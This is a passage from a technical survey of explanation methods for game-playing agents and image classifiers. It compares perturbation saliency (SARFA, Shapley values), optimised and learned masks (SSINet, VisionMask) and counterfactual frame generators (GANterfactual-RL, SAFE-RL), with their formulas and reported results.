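These numbers measure agreement with human experts, which is not quite the same as fidelity to the agent. In a puzzle with one correct move, a strong chess engine and a strong player probably depend on the same pieces. An agent that chose the right move for a bad reason would be a harder test, because a map that matched the experts would then be wrong. The agent tested was Stockfish 10, which was built without reinforcement learning. It searches through possible moves and rates the resulting positions with a hand-designed formula. Puri and colleagues also drew maps for Leela Zero, a chess program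 trained by reinforcement learning, and found the same contrast between the methods, but only in examples.

Some of the Stockfish examples are still convincing. In one, the engine sacrifices its queen by capturing a pawn on h7. The map highlights the queen, a rook and a bishop. Once the king takes the queen, the rook gives checkmate, and the bishop guards the king's escape square. In another position, the researchers made a separate map for each of the engine's three top-ranked moves. A pawn on g7 was highlighted only in the map for the queen move that protects it. A score that adds up changes over all actions would have given the same map for all three moves.

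The researchers compared the methods on a Go position in which MiniGo, a trained agent, was about to rescue three threatened black stones by surrounding four white ones. The squared-change map highlighted nearly every stone on the board, while the map based on the fall in Q-value highlighted only a few. SARFA highlighted the four white stones and the black stones around them.

For Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, Puri and colleagues reused the agents, frames and blur from Greydanus and colleagues and changed only the score. The new maps covered smaller areas, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. The researchers judged them by eye, and nobody had marked which parts of those frames mattered. The most direct evidence that SARFA's chess maps carry useful information is a study in which players solved more puzzles with the maps than without them.

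### The units of the Q-values

A softmax over logits gives an agent's actual policy, but a softmax over Q-values usually doesn't, because a DQN takes the action with the largest value. When the probabilities in SARFA's formula come from Q-values, they depend on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the ideal Q-values by ten, while the best action stays the same. The table shows how this affects two of the perturbations from the worked example.

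| Q-values multiplied by | SARFA, chosen action gets worse | SARFA, one rival improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

Rescaling the Q-values changes the regions' ranking as well as their brightness. When Q-values are small, the region that supports the chosen action scores higher than the region that only kept a rival action's Q-value down, but when they are large, its score is almost negligible by comparison. In the bottom row, the chosen action's probability starts near 1 and falls only to 0.95 after the first perturbation, whereas the second leaves two actions tied at 0.5.

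Small gaps between Q-values cause the opposite problem. In the earlier Seaquest example, a perturbation reversed the agent's choice by shifting its top two Q-values from 15.00 and 14.96 to 14.97 and 14.98. If the agent had only those two actions, SARFA would give the perturbed region a score of only 0.02.

Softmax probabilities depend on the unit in which moves are scored. Chess engines usually report evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If two moves are worth 0.5 and 0.3 pawns, a softmax over those values gives the better move a probability of 0.55. If the same values are entered as 50 and 30 centipawns, the probability is practically 1.

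One remedy is to convert evaluations into a unit with a fixed meaning before comparing them. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, converts a score of $s$ centipawns into White's chance of winning with a formula from the chess site Lichess, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-0.00368 s})$, so a one-pawn advantage becomes a 59% chance. But the curve flattens in lopsided positions, so a piece can look unimportant just because White is winning easily. White's chance drops by 25 percentage points when a three-pawn lead disappears, but by only 6 when a nine-pawn lead shrinks to six.

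### Pieces that matter together

Object saliency and SARFA both perturb one thing at a time, and Puri and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce incorrect maps when features depend on each other. Suppose two white rooks guard the same square, and White's chance of winning is 0.8 if at least one is on the board but 0.2 if both are gone. Removing either rook alone changes nothing, so both score zero, even though White needs one of them. If White instead needed both rooks, removing either would lower the chance by 0.6, and the two scores would add up to twice the effect of removing both.

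Zuo and colleagues' main objection to SARFA and to the blur is that, because each perturbation tests one local feature, the high-scoring regions together may not be enough to produce the agent's action. They tested this by using each saliency map as an observation mask, keeping the high-scoring pixels and replacing the others with background, and checking whether the agent still chose the same action. With SARFA's maps, it did so in only 16.9% of frames in Super Mario Bros. and 44.8% in Seaquest, but in 97.6% in a simple driving simulation. With the blur's maps, the figures were 16.9%, 44.6% and 92.7%.

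Joint effects probably explain some of these failures, but not necessarily all. SARFA's scores rank regions by importance. Using them as a mask turns a pixel with a score of 0.4 into a blend of 40% original and 60% background, and the agent has never seen such faded frames. Zuo and colleagues' own method did far better in Super Mario Bros., at 95.9%, but they had trained it to produce masks that preserve the action.

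Removing features in combination addresses the problem directly. Spinnato uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. For a position with $n$ pieces besides the kings, the value of piece $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the full set of those pieces, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out piece $i$, and $f$ is White's chance of winning with only that group and the two kings on the board. The formula adds the pieces in every possible order and averages how much each one changes White's chance of winning when it is added. In the example with two interchangeable rooks, whichever is added first contributes 0.6 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.3. The shares always sum to the total change from adding all the pieces.

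The values are also signed. In one position, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because it blocks checkmates that White would have in several of the reduced positions. In another position, a white rook with open lines is worth 0.56 to White, while a hemmed-in black rook is worth only 0.32 to Black.

This takes far more computation. Fourteen pieces form 16,384 groups, which Spinnato gives as the practical limit, at about five minutes per position on a laptop. A full board has 30 pieces besides the kings and more than a billion groups. Many of the reduced positions could never arise from the game, and some are illegal. When a position is illegal, Spinnato lets the other side move, and if it is still illegal, counts it as a draw. A Shapley value is therefore an average over many strange boards and doesn't measure how much losing the piece now would hurt the player.

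Spinnato also divides up a different output, the evaluation of the whole position, so White's queen would rightly get a large share even if it had nothing to do with the next move. One could apply the same averaging to $\Delta p$, and Puri and colleagues list such combinations as future work.

Neither SARFA nor Spinnato's method can score a king, because removing it would make the chess position illegal. In a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, the best move was a quiet move by the white king, so the Shapley values could not measure the importance of the piece that made it. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* gets around this by moving pieces to other squares as well as removing them. It uses LIME, which fits a simple model to an agent's responses to many altered inputs, and on 102 puzzles it performed about as well as the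 best existing methods.

Empty squares are harder to score because they have no piece to remove, yet an open file can be the whole reason for a rook move. Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces to empty squares to test how much their emptiness matters to the move.

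## Masks found by optimisation or by a network

Trying every combination of pieces is barely feasible on a chessboard and infeasible for a frame with thousands of pixels. An optimiser can search for one informative combination instead. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, did this for image classifiers by searching for the smallest region whose removal sharply reduces the score for a class. Later researchers trained networks to produce masks marking such regions in one step, and then adapted those networks to agents.

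### Searching for the smallest mask

The search adjusts an observation mask $m$ (1 keeps a pixel, 0 removes it). For an image $x_0$ and a class $c$, it minimises

$$\lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The first term adds up how much of the image the mask removes. In the second, $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the altered image and $f_c$ is the probability the classifier gives the class. Fong and Vedaldi tried filling the removed parts with a constant average colour, random noise, or a blur with a width of up to 10 pixels.

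The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each pixel removed. Suppose removing the best 10 pixels lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.10, and removing the best 30 lowers it to 0.02.

| Pixels removed | Class score | Total if λ = 0.01 | Total if λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

The search would return the 10-pixel mask with the higher penalty on mask size and the 30-pixel mask with the lower one, for the same classifier and image.

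Gradient descent finds the mask by adjusting all its pixels slightly at each of 300 steps. It starts from a blurred disc that already removes 99% of the score, measured against a fully blurred image. This starting point helps with the two interchangeable rooks in the chess example, because when both are removed, restoring either one brings the score back. If the search started with both rooks in place, removing a little of either would not change the score, so there would be no gradient to follow.

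An optimiser will also exploit any quirk of the network that lowers the score with little change to the image. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask drew sharp marks in the sky instead of removing a pole, and the classifier no longer recognised the image. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. Replacing pixels with noise or a constant colour made this easier than blurring them, because noise and constant colours allow sharp contrasts.

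Fong and Vedaldi used two devices against such masks. They made the mask coarse and smooth, by optimising a grid of only 28 by 28 values, enlarging it eightfold and penalising differences between neighbouring values. They also shifted the image against the mask by up to 3 pixels at random, so that a mask could not depend on exact alignment. The full objective is

$$\lambda_1 \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau), m))\bigr]$$

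where $\nabla m(u)$ is the change in the mask around the point $u$, the exponent $\beta$ is 3, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ averages over the random shifts $\tau$.

Fong and Vedaldi also tested their masks with the pointing game, which measures how often the strongest point of a map falls on the object named by the class. On about 20,000 photographs, the masks scored 37.5%, compared with 27.9% for always pointing at the centre. But moving a blurred disc across the image, much like the sliding blur for Atari agents, scored 45.4%. They had not expected their masks to do well, since the smallest region that destroys a class score need not be where a person would point. For a photograph of chocolate sauce, their mask removed the spoon and left most of the jar, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the class score more than blurring the jar did. The training photographs for that class seemed to contain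 more spoons than jars.

They also noticed that their masks failed on very small objects and blamed the size and smoothness penalties. This is a serious limitation for Atari games, where the ball may be one or two pixels across.

### Enough to keep, or enough to destroy

The objective above describes what Fong and Vedaldi call the deletion game. In the preservation game, the search looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else disappears:

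$$\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The two games can produce different masks for the same network. In the earlier example, the agent can work out the ball's path from any three of its four stacked frames, so preserving its action requires showing the ball in three frames, while destroying the action requires hiding it in two. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show the difference with a photograph of several seals. The smallest sufficient region was part of one seal's face, which was enough to keep the classifier over 90% confident. The smallest destroying region was much larger, because it had to cover every seal. A reader who saw only the first mask might conclude that the other seals didn't matter.

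Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, went back to the problem of the price $\lambda$. A class score, an area and a measure of smoothness have no common unit, so no particular exchange rate between them is right. They fix the area in advance and search only for the mask with the greatest effect:

$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \lVert m \rVert_1 = a\lvert\Omega\rvert}{\operatorname{argmax}} \Phi(m \otimes x)$$

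In this formula $\Phi$ is the classifier's score, $m \otimes x$ is the image with everything outside the mask blurred, $a$ is the fraction of the image to keep, $\lvert\Omega\rvert$ is the number of pixels, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks. To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values and penalises their distance from a target list. For a ten-pixel image and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros followed by two ones. The penalty also pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, so fewer pixels are partly blurred.

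Repeating the search for several areas gives the extremal perturbation, the smallest mask that keeps the score at a chosen level, such as the score for the whole image. In practice, it is the smallest only among smooth masks of the areas tried (5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image), and only if the search has found the best mask of each size. A 5% mask on an 80 by 80 game frame covers 320 pixels, while a ball two pixels wide covers four, so a researcher would have to choose much smaller areas for most Atari games.

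In 98.45% of the test photographs, allowing a larger mask never lowered the score, up to the area at which the score matched that of the whole image. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than showing all of it. The rest of the picture may have lowered the porcupine score, or the optimiser may have found a masked image that happens to score highly.

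### One network in place of many searches

Finding a mask by optimisation takes hundreds of steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network. At 300 steps per frame, a 2,000-frame video from Greydanus and colleagues would need 600,000 steps. Dabkowski and Gal avoided this search by training a second network to output the mask directly, which it does at more than 100 masks per second once trained. Researchers call this amortisation, because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later explanation needs little.

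Write $p(m)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the class when it sees the image through the mask $m$. The mask network minimises one objective over many images:

$$-\ln p(m) + \lambda_1\, p(1 - m)^{\lambda_2} + \lambda_3\, \overline{m} + \lambda_4\, \mathrm{TV}(m)$$

The first term implements the preservation game. The second implements the deletion game by inverting the mask, so that only the supposedly unimportant part of the image remains. The last two keep the mask small and smooth, where $\overline{m}$ is its average value and $\mathrm{TV}(m)$ measures its roughness. Dabkowski and Gal used 250,000 photographs and trained a separate mask network for each of three classifiers.

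At first, their network outlined the dominant object in the picture, whichever class it was supposed to explain. They fixed this by giving the network a class absent from the picture 30% of the time and penalising anything the mask then kept. They also varied the fill at random, using a blur half the time and a random colour with noise the other half, so that the network could not adapt to one kind of removal.

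Boxes drawn around the masks from Dabkowski and Gal's network missed the labelled object in 36.9% of photographs, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's search and 46.3% for a box in the centre. Dabkowski and Gal think a search overfits to a single image, whereas a network has to find patterns that work across many images. But a network can also learn to outline objects in general. If a classifier recognised polar bears only by the snow, a faithful mask would mark the snow and fail the box test.

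### SSINet: keeping the agent's action

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to agents with a mask network called SSINet. It plays the preservation game only. The mask $f(s)$ multiplies the observation $s$, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \pi(f(s_i) \odot s_i) - \pi(s_i) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f(s_i) \rVert_1$$

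The first term keeps the policy $\pi$ close to what it was on the full observation, and the second keeps the mask small. Shi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.04. They must have averaged the mask over the pixels, because with a plain sum, keeping just 25 pixels would add as much to the objective as the largest possible change in the probabilities.

SSINet trains on 50,000 observations and actions recorded while the target agent plays, so nobody has to label data by hand. It reuses the agent's early layers to process the image and trains only the layers that turn the result into a mask. This reduces the training needed, but the early layers have to suit a mask network, so Shi and colleagues built their agents with layers that do.

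Multiplying by a mask turns removed pixels black, which fails if the important object is already black. This happened in the Atari game Tennis, so Shi and colleagues brightened every pixel slightly before applying the mask. The mask also has one value per position, shared by all the stacked frames, so it cannot show whether the ball is at a position now or was there in an earlier frame.

The main test of SSINet used Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the agent sees a colour camera image and sets its speed and steering. The agent learned on one map and then drove on ten. The masks kept mostly the white line at the road's edge and the yellow dashes in the middle. Raising $\alpha$ narrowed them to the inner sides of the lines and the stretch nearest the car. On nine of the ten maps, the agent earned a higher average reward with the masked image than with the full one.

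Shi and colleagues take this as proof that the masks keep what is relevant to the task and filter out the rest. It is weaker evidence about what the agent relies on. If the agent drives better with the scenery hidden, the scenery was affecting its driving, so a faithful account of its decisions on the full image would have to include that effect.

A related result has the same weakness. The researchers trained several mask networks for one agent with different values of $\alpha$, and marked by hand the two lines a driver should watch. They scored each mask by multiplying the share of the lines it kept by the share of the background it removed. This score explained between 50% and 76% of the variation in return on four maps. So masks that resemble a person's idea of the task help the agent drive, but this doesn't establish that the agent was using the image the way a person would.

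On two harder maps, the agent got stuck at a corner between grass and a lake, and the mask drifted from the edge line to the grass and water. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to this change, which they call an attention shift. However, the agent had never seen such a corner, and presumably neither had the mask network, so the drift could be an error in the explanation. Painting out the lake and checking whether the agent recovered would help distinguish between these possibilities.

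SSINet handles each observation separately. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also trains a separate network to produce masks, but aims to explain behaviour over a longer period. It therefore constrains the masks to be consistent with the causal relations between successive observations and decisions.

### VisionMask: one map for every action

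SSINet produces a single mask, so it can't show which parts of the input supported the actions the agent didn't choose. Zuo and colleagues therefore designed their mask network, VisionMask, to output one map per action. They point out that a good classifier gives every wrong label a probability near zero, while an agent may rate its second choice almost as highly as its first.

Write $z_{ij}$ for the logit of action $j$ when the agent sees the frame through the map for action $i$, and let $a$ be the action it took. Leaving out constant factors, the two central terms of the loss are

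$$L_{\text{pos}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ai}}}, \qquad L_{\text{neg}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

$L_{\text{pos}}$ is small if the agent still picks $a$ when it sees the frame through the map for $a$. $L_{\text{neg}}$ is small if the maps for the other actions hide the evidence for $a$. Suppose there are three actions and the map for $a$ gives logits of (2, 0, 0), with $a$ first. Then $L_{\text{pos}}$ is 0.24. $L_{\text{neg}}$ is 1.10 if all three maps are identical, and falls to 0.24 if the other two maps lower the logit of $a$ to 0.

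This second term has the same flaw as the squared change in logits. If the other two maps produce (0, −2, −2), $L_{\text{neg}}$ is again 0.24, although they have only shifted all the logits by the same amount and hidden nothing that affects the choice. No term requires the map for an unchosen action to make the agent take that action. On that frame, such a map is trained to leave out what supports the chosen action, which is not quite the same as showing what favoured the alternative.

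The loss has two more terms. The first inverts each map and pushes the agent's action probabilities towards being equal, since irrelevant pixels should give the agent no reason to prefer one action. The second controls the size of the maps. Zuo and colleagues describe it as an upper limit that lets the map for an unchosen action be empty, but the formula they print penalises maps that are smaller than the target area as well as those that are larger.

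VisionMask was trained on roughly 8,000 to 16,000 recorded observations and actions per environment, with another tenth of each recording held out for testing. The six environments were Super Mario Bros., three Atari games, the first-person shooter VizDoom and a highway simulator. Removed pixels were replaced with a background chosen by hand for each environment, such as an empty sea for Seaquest. The table gives the percentage of test frames in which the masks preserved the agent's action. Explainer is an earlier mask network for image classifiers, and RISE scores pixels by applying many random masks.

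| Environment | VisionMask | Explainer | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 95.9 | 92.2 | 80.5 |
| Enduro | 98.7 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 | 95.3 | 92.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Highway | 98.1 | 95.0 | 82.5 |

Most of the improvement over the blur and SARFA comes from training a mask network, since Explainer also trains one and has most of the same improvement. The figures for RISE show a weakness in the measure, which would give 100% to a mask that kept the whole frame. RISE's maps are almost uniform and keep a little of every part of the frame. The test frames also come from the same recorded play as the training frames, so the table doesn't show how well the masks work in unfamiliar situations.

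Zuo and colleagues tested some maps directly on the agent, in hand-picked frames, by erasing what the maps highlighted. In one Seaquest frame, the submarine was about to dive with a full tank of air, and the map gave the air gauge 53.5% of the importance. When they erased half the gauge, the agent stayed at the surface. In a frame from Super Mario Bros., erasing a brick wall changed the kind of jump Mario made, but erasing the ground behind him changed nothing.

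### Attention built into the agent

Saulières lists SSINet among the attention methods, alongside agents with built-in attention mechanisms. Their maps can look alike but are produced differently. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an agent that has to query its view of the game through a narrow bottleneck. Its attention map records which parts of the view it used. The agent played Atari games about as well as the leading agents of the time.

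An attention map is part of the computation that produces the action, whereas a mask from SSINet or VisionMask comes from a second network, which can misrepresent the first. However, the agent must have attention from the start of training. To explain an existing agent, someone would have to train a new one with attention, and the maps would then explain the new agent, not the original. Attention maps can also be less exact than they look. If the attention acts on features from earlier layers, each position already mixes information from the pixels around it.

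### When the mask gives the answer away

A mask network receives the whole observation, so it can infer the action and encode it in the shape of the mask. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on handwritten digits with L2X, a method that trains two networks together. The first network selects pixels, and the second names the digit from those pixels alone. When L2X could select only one pixel, the second network was right 96.0% of the time. No single pixel identifies a digit, so the first network had recognised the digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel it selected.

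Jethani and colleagues exposed the code by training another classifier on images with randomly chosen pixels hidden, so that the positions carried no information about the label. Given L2X's pixels, this classifier was right only 11.4% of the time, close to guessing among ten digits. They also proved that if the image fully determines the label, and there are at least as many pixels as labels, the best solution for such a pair of networks never selects more than one pixel. An Atari agent that always takes its top-rated action meets both conditions, because the image determines its action and there are at most 18 actions but thousands of pixels.

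A second proof shows that when one feature determines which others matter, the selecting network can use that feature to choose the mask but leave it out of the mask. In Seaquest, for example, the mask could show the sharks when there is plenty of air and the surface when air is low, without ever showing the air gauge.

Both proofs assume that the two networks learn together. SSINet and VisionMask keep the target agent's weights fixed, so the agent can't learn a code. A mask could still trigger the right action just because of how the agent happens to respond to odd images. Jethani and colleagues make this objection to Dabkowski and Gal's method, whose masked images are off-distribution inputs for the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph of a cat almost invisibly but stops the classifier from recognising the cat.

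The shapes a mask can add to an image depend on the image. Multiplying by a mask with values between 0 and 1 can produce any grey shape on a bright surface, so in Duckietown a mask could in principle add a line to the grass. It can't add anything to a black background, because black multiplied by any number is still black. VisionMask fills with the background colour, so it also can't add a shape where the frame shows only background.

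To compare methods, Shi and colleagues trained new agents on masked frames. In Enduro, agents that saw only the pixels in SSINet's masks scored 2,755 on average, against 1,741 with masks from the sliding blur and 820 with masks from gradients. SSINet's masks also led to the highest scores in Seaquest and Space Invaders. But SSINet computes its masks from the layers that the original agent uses to choose its actions, so a new agent could learn to read the masks' outlines as a code for those choices. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns of this risk when evaluators retrain a model on altered inputs. The blur and gradient masks also come from the original agent and could leak its choices, so it is unclear how much of SSINet's lead reflects better explanations.

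The check with randomly hidden pixels would also work for agents. A researcher could train a network to predict the agent's action from randomly masked frames, then test whether it predicts well from frames masked by SSINet or VisionMask. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Zuo and colleagues report such a test. Masks that passed it could still encode the action. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a deliberate attempt to cheat the check on film reviews by choosing words that correlate strongly with the label to be signalled. The evaluator recovered the label from ten words 83.7% of the time, and the check did not flag them.

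## Counterfactual images: the smallest change that alters the action

A mask can show that an agent needed to see a ghost, but not how the scene would have to change for the agent to act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man. The agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill in the corner, and it is unclear whether it is avoiding a ghost or has failed to recognise the path. In an altered frame without the ghost, the agent takes the shortest path, so it was probably avoiding the ghost.

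The altered frame is a counterfactual state, an idea that Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, introduced for Atari agents. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ on observation $s$. A counterfactual state $s'$ for another action $a'$ solves

$$\min_{s'} d(s, s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \underset{b}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \pi(b \mid s') = a'$$

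where $d$ measures the size of the change.

The smallest change that alters the action is often useless as an explanation, because it may be noise as hard to see as the change to Dabkowski and Gal's cat photograph. When Olson and colleagues tried an existing method that edits pixels directly, it produced frames that were either identical to the original or covered in "snow". A useful method therefore has to restrict the changes it considers, for example to those that produce frames that look like the game. The explanation then depends on that restriction as well as on the agent.

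### Swapping parts between images

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, explain image classifiers using only changes copied from a second real image. Suppose a network labels a photograph $I$ as a crested auklet, and someone asks why it didn't label it as a red-faced cormorant. The method takes another photograph $I'$ that the network labels as a red-faced cormorant, and searches for the fewest parts of $I'$ that would change the label of $I$ if copied into it.

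The early layers of the network, $f$, turn an image into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes one region. The remaining layers turn the grid into class scores. The method copies cells of this grid instead of patches of pixels:

$$f(I^*) = (1 - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

Here $a$ is 1 for each cell to replace and 0 for each cell to keep. The matrix $P$ rearranges the cells of the second image, so a beak can come from anywhere in it.

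Checking every combination of swaps would take too long, so the method makes one swap at a time. For bird photographs the grid is 7 by 7, so the first step tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of cells and keeps the swap that most raises the score for cormorant. Later steps repeat this with the remaining cells until the label changes. The change took an average of 5.3 swaps when the second species resembled the first, and 7.4 when the researchers picked the second species at random.

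The swaps happen inside the grid, so the network never processes an edited photograph. Goyal and colleagues paste the matching patches together only as an illustration, and in one case a bird's long legs replace another bird's head. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) reduces such mismatches by requiring both regions to show the same part of the object. For games, Olson and colleagues reject region swaps because the resulting images can easily break the rules. For instance, copying the region around Ms. Pac-Man from another frame could produce a maze with two of her.

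### Drawing a new frame

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) train a network to draw the whole frame. They build on earlier work in which a network encoded a flower's shape and background but not its colour, and could then redraw the flower in any colour. Their method uses the agent's action probabilities in place of the colour.

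An encoder $E$ compresses the current frame into 16 numbers, and a generator $G$ redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. If the only goal were an accurate copy, the generator could rely on the 16 numbers alone, and changing the probabilities would have no effect. To prevent this, the researchers train a third network, the discriminator $D$, to predict the probabilities from the 16 numbers. They also train the encoder to make that prediction as uncertain as possible, which strips the code of information about the action. Write $z = A(s)$ for the 256 numbers in the agent's second-to-last layer, and $\pi(z)$ for the action probabilities that follow from them. For one frame, the three losses are

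$$L_{AE} = \lVert G(E(s), \pi(z)) - s \rVert^2, \quad L_D = \lVert D(E(s)) - \pi(z) \rVert^2, \quad L_{Adv} = -\lambda H(D(E(s)))$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when the discriminator gives every action the same probability. Changing the probabilities barely changes the picture when $\lambda$ is low, and a high $\lambda$ distorts the picture.

The next step is to choose the probabilities to give the generator. Setting the desired action to 1 and the others to 0 could describe an output that the agent never produces. The researchers instead search for a plausible internal state of the agent that is close to the real one. They first train a Wasserstein autoencoder, a pair of networks $E_W$ and $D_W$ that compress $z$ into 128 numbers and restore it. Its training arranges these codes so that moving a short way from one code usually leads to another realistic internal state. From the code for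 the current frame, gradient descent then looks for a code $z_w$ that minimises

$$\lVert z_w - E_W(A(s)) \rVert^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_W(z_w), a')\bigr)$$

The first term keeps the code close to the original, and the second rewards a high probability of the desired action $a'$. The method decodes the result, computes the new action probabilities, and passes them to the generator along with the original 16 numbers.

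Minimizing this formula doesn't necessarily find the smallest change that alters the action. Suppose one code is at a squared distance of 0.3 and gives $a'$ a probability of 0.6, which is enough to make it the agent's choice. Its total is 0.3 − 0.92 = −0.62. Another code is at a squared distance of 2 and gives $a'$ a probability of 0.999, for a total of 2 − 6.91 = −4.91. The second code has the lower total, although the first already changes the action. Gradient descent starts at the original code and may stop before it reaches the second one, so the size of the change also depends on how long the search runs.

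Some of the counterfactual images are easy to interpret. In Q\*bert, a game of hopping around a pyramid to recolour its squares, the agent would hop up and to the left if it had already visited the square up and to the right. In Seaquest, it would turn the submarine around and fire if an enemy appeared on the left. But another Seaquest image contains two submarines, which never appear together in the training data.

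Small objects such as bullets sometimes disappear from the generated images, because omitting a few pixels adds little to the loss. The researchers reduce this problem by ignoring very small errors, so that thousands of nearly correct background pixels don't outweigh one missing bullet. If a bullet still disappears, a viewer could mistake its absence for the reason the agent stopped dodging.

A more basic weakness is that the method never tests the finished image on the agent. The generator learns which frames usually accompany certain action probabilities, but nothing in its training requires the agent to take the desired action when given the new frame.

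### Treating each action as a kind of image

GANterfactual-RL includes the desired action directly in the generator's training. Huber and colleagues group recorded frames by the action the agent took, such as "move left" or "move right". Translating a frame from one group to another then resembles turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. They use StarGAN, an existing network for translating images between several groups.

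StarGAN trains a generator and a discriminator against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real frames from generated ones and to predict which action the agent takes in a frame. The generator receives a frame $s$ and a desired action $a'$, and its training has three aims. The new frame should pass as real, the discriminator should assign it to $a'$, and translating it back to the original action $a$ should restore the original frame:

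$$L_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert s - G(G(s, a'), a) \rVert_1\bigr]$$

This last term is supposed to keep the change small, but it only requires the change to be reversible. A generator that shifted the whole maze two pixels right and then back would have a reconstruction loss of zero.

The method needs no access to the agent's weights or internal layers, because it uses the agent only to label the recorded frames with actions. However, the generator is trained on feedback from the discriminator, which only imitates the agent and may mispredict its actions on unusual frames.

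Huber and colleagues compared their method with Olson's on three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards and two Space Invaders agents, one of which could not see its own ship. Validity is the percentage of generated frames in which the agent takes the desired action.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson | Unchanged pixel values, GANterfactual-RL | Unchanged pixel values, Olson | Seconds per frame, GANterfactual-RL | Seconds per frame, Olson |
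|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, standard reward | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% | 0.011 | 0.085 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, power pills only | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% | 0.011 | 0.566 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, survival | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% | 0.011 | 6.180 |
| Space Invaders, ship hidden | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% | 0.011 | 0.020 |

GANterfactual-RL did better on every measure, but between 30% and 54% of its frames failed to produce the desired action. Olson's method did little better than chance, which is 20% for the five actions in Ms. Pac-Man and 17% for the six in Space Invaders.

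The researchers also measured proximity, which is 1 minus the average change in pixel brightness as a fraction of the full range. GANterfactual-RL scored 0.995 to 0.998 and Olson's method 0.992 to 0.995. Proximity is almost certain to be high in these games, because erasing an object that covers 0.5% of the frame can lower it by at most 0.005.

GANterfactual-RL succeeded partly because of how Huber and colleagues prepared the data. They discarded frames with random exploratory actions, removed duplicates and balanced the number of frames per action. Without these steps, validity for the first Ms. Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%.

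The validity test is imperfect. These agents receive four stacked frames, but both methods generate only the newest one. Huber and colleagues gave the agent four copies of that frame, so its input showed no motion. The missing motion may have caused some pictures to fail the test and others to pass.

### Using saliency to confine the change

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, address the missing motion by generating all four frames. They also use the target agent itself during training, so the generator learns to raise the probability that the real agent gives to the desired action. To limit where the generator makes changes, they compute a saliency map $m$ of the original frames with Eigen-CAM, a method that uses the agent's internal layers, and add a penalty:

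$$L_{fuse} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert (s - s') \odot (1 - m) \rVert_1\bigr]$$

Changing a pixel's brightness by 100 levels adds 10 to this penalty if the pixel's saliency is 0.9, and 90 if it is 0.1. A further loss trains the generator to predict the saliency maps of its own altered frames. The researchers tested the two additions separately on a DQN agent in a highway simulator.

| Penalty outside salient areas | Saliency prediction | Pixels changed | Validity |
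|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 78% | 77% |
| No | Yes | 77% | 95% |
| Yes | No | 55% | 81% |
| Yes | Yes | 58% | 100% |

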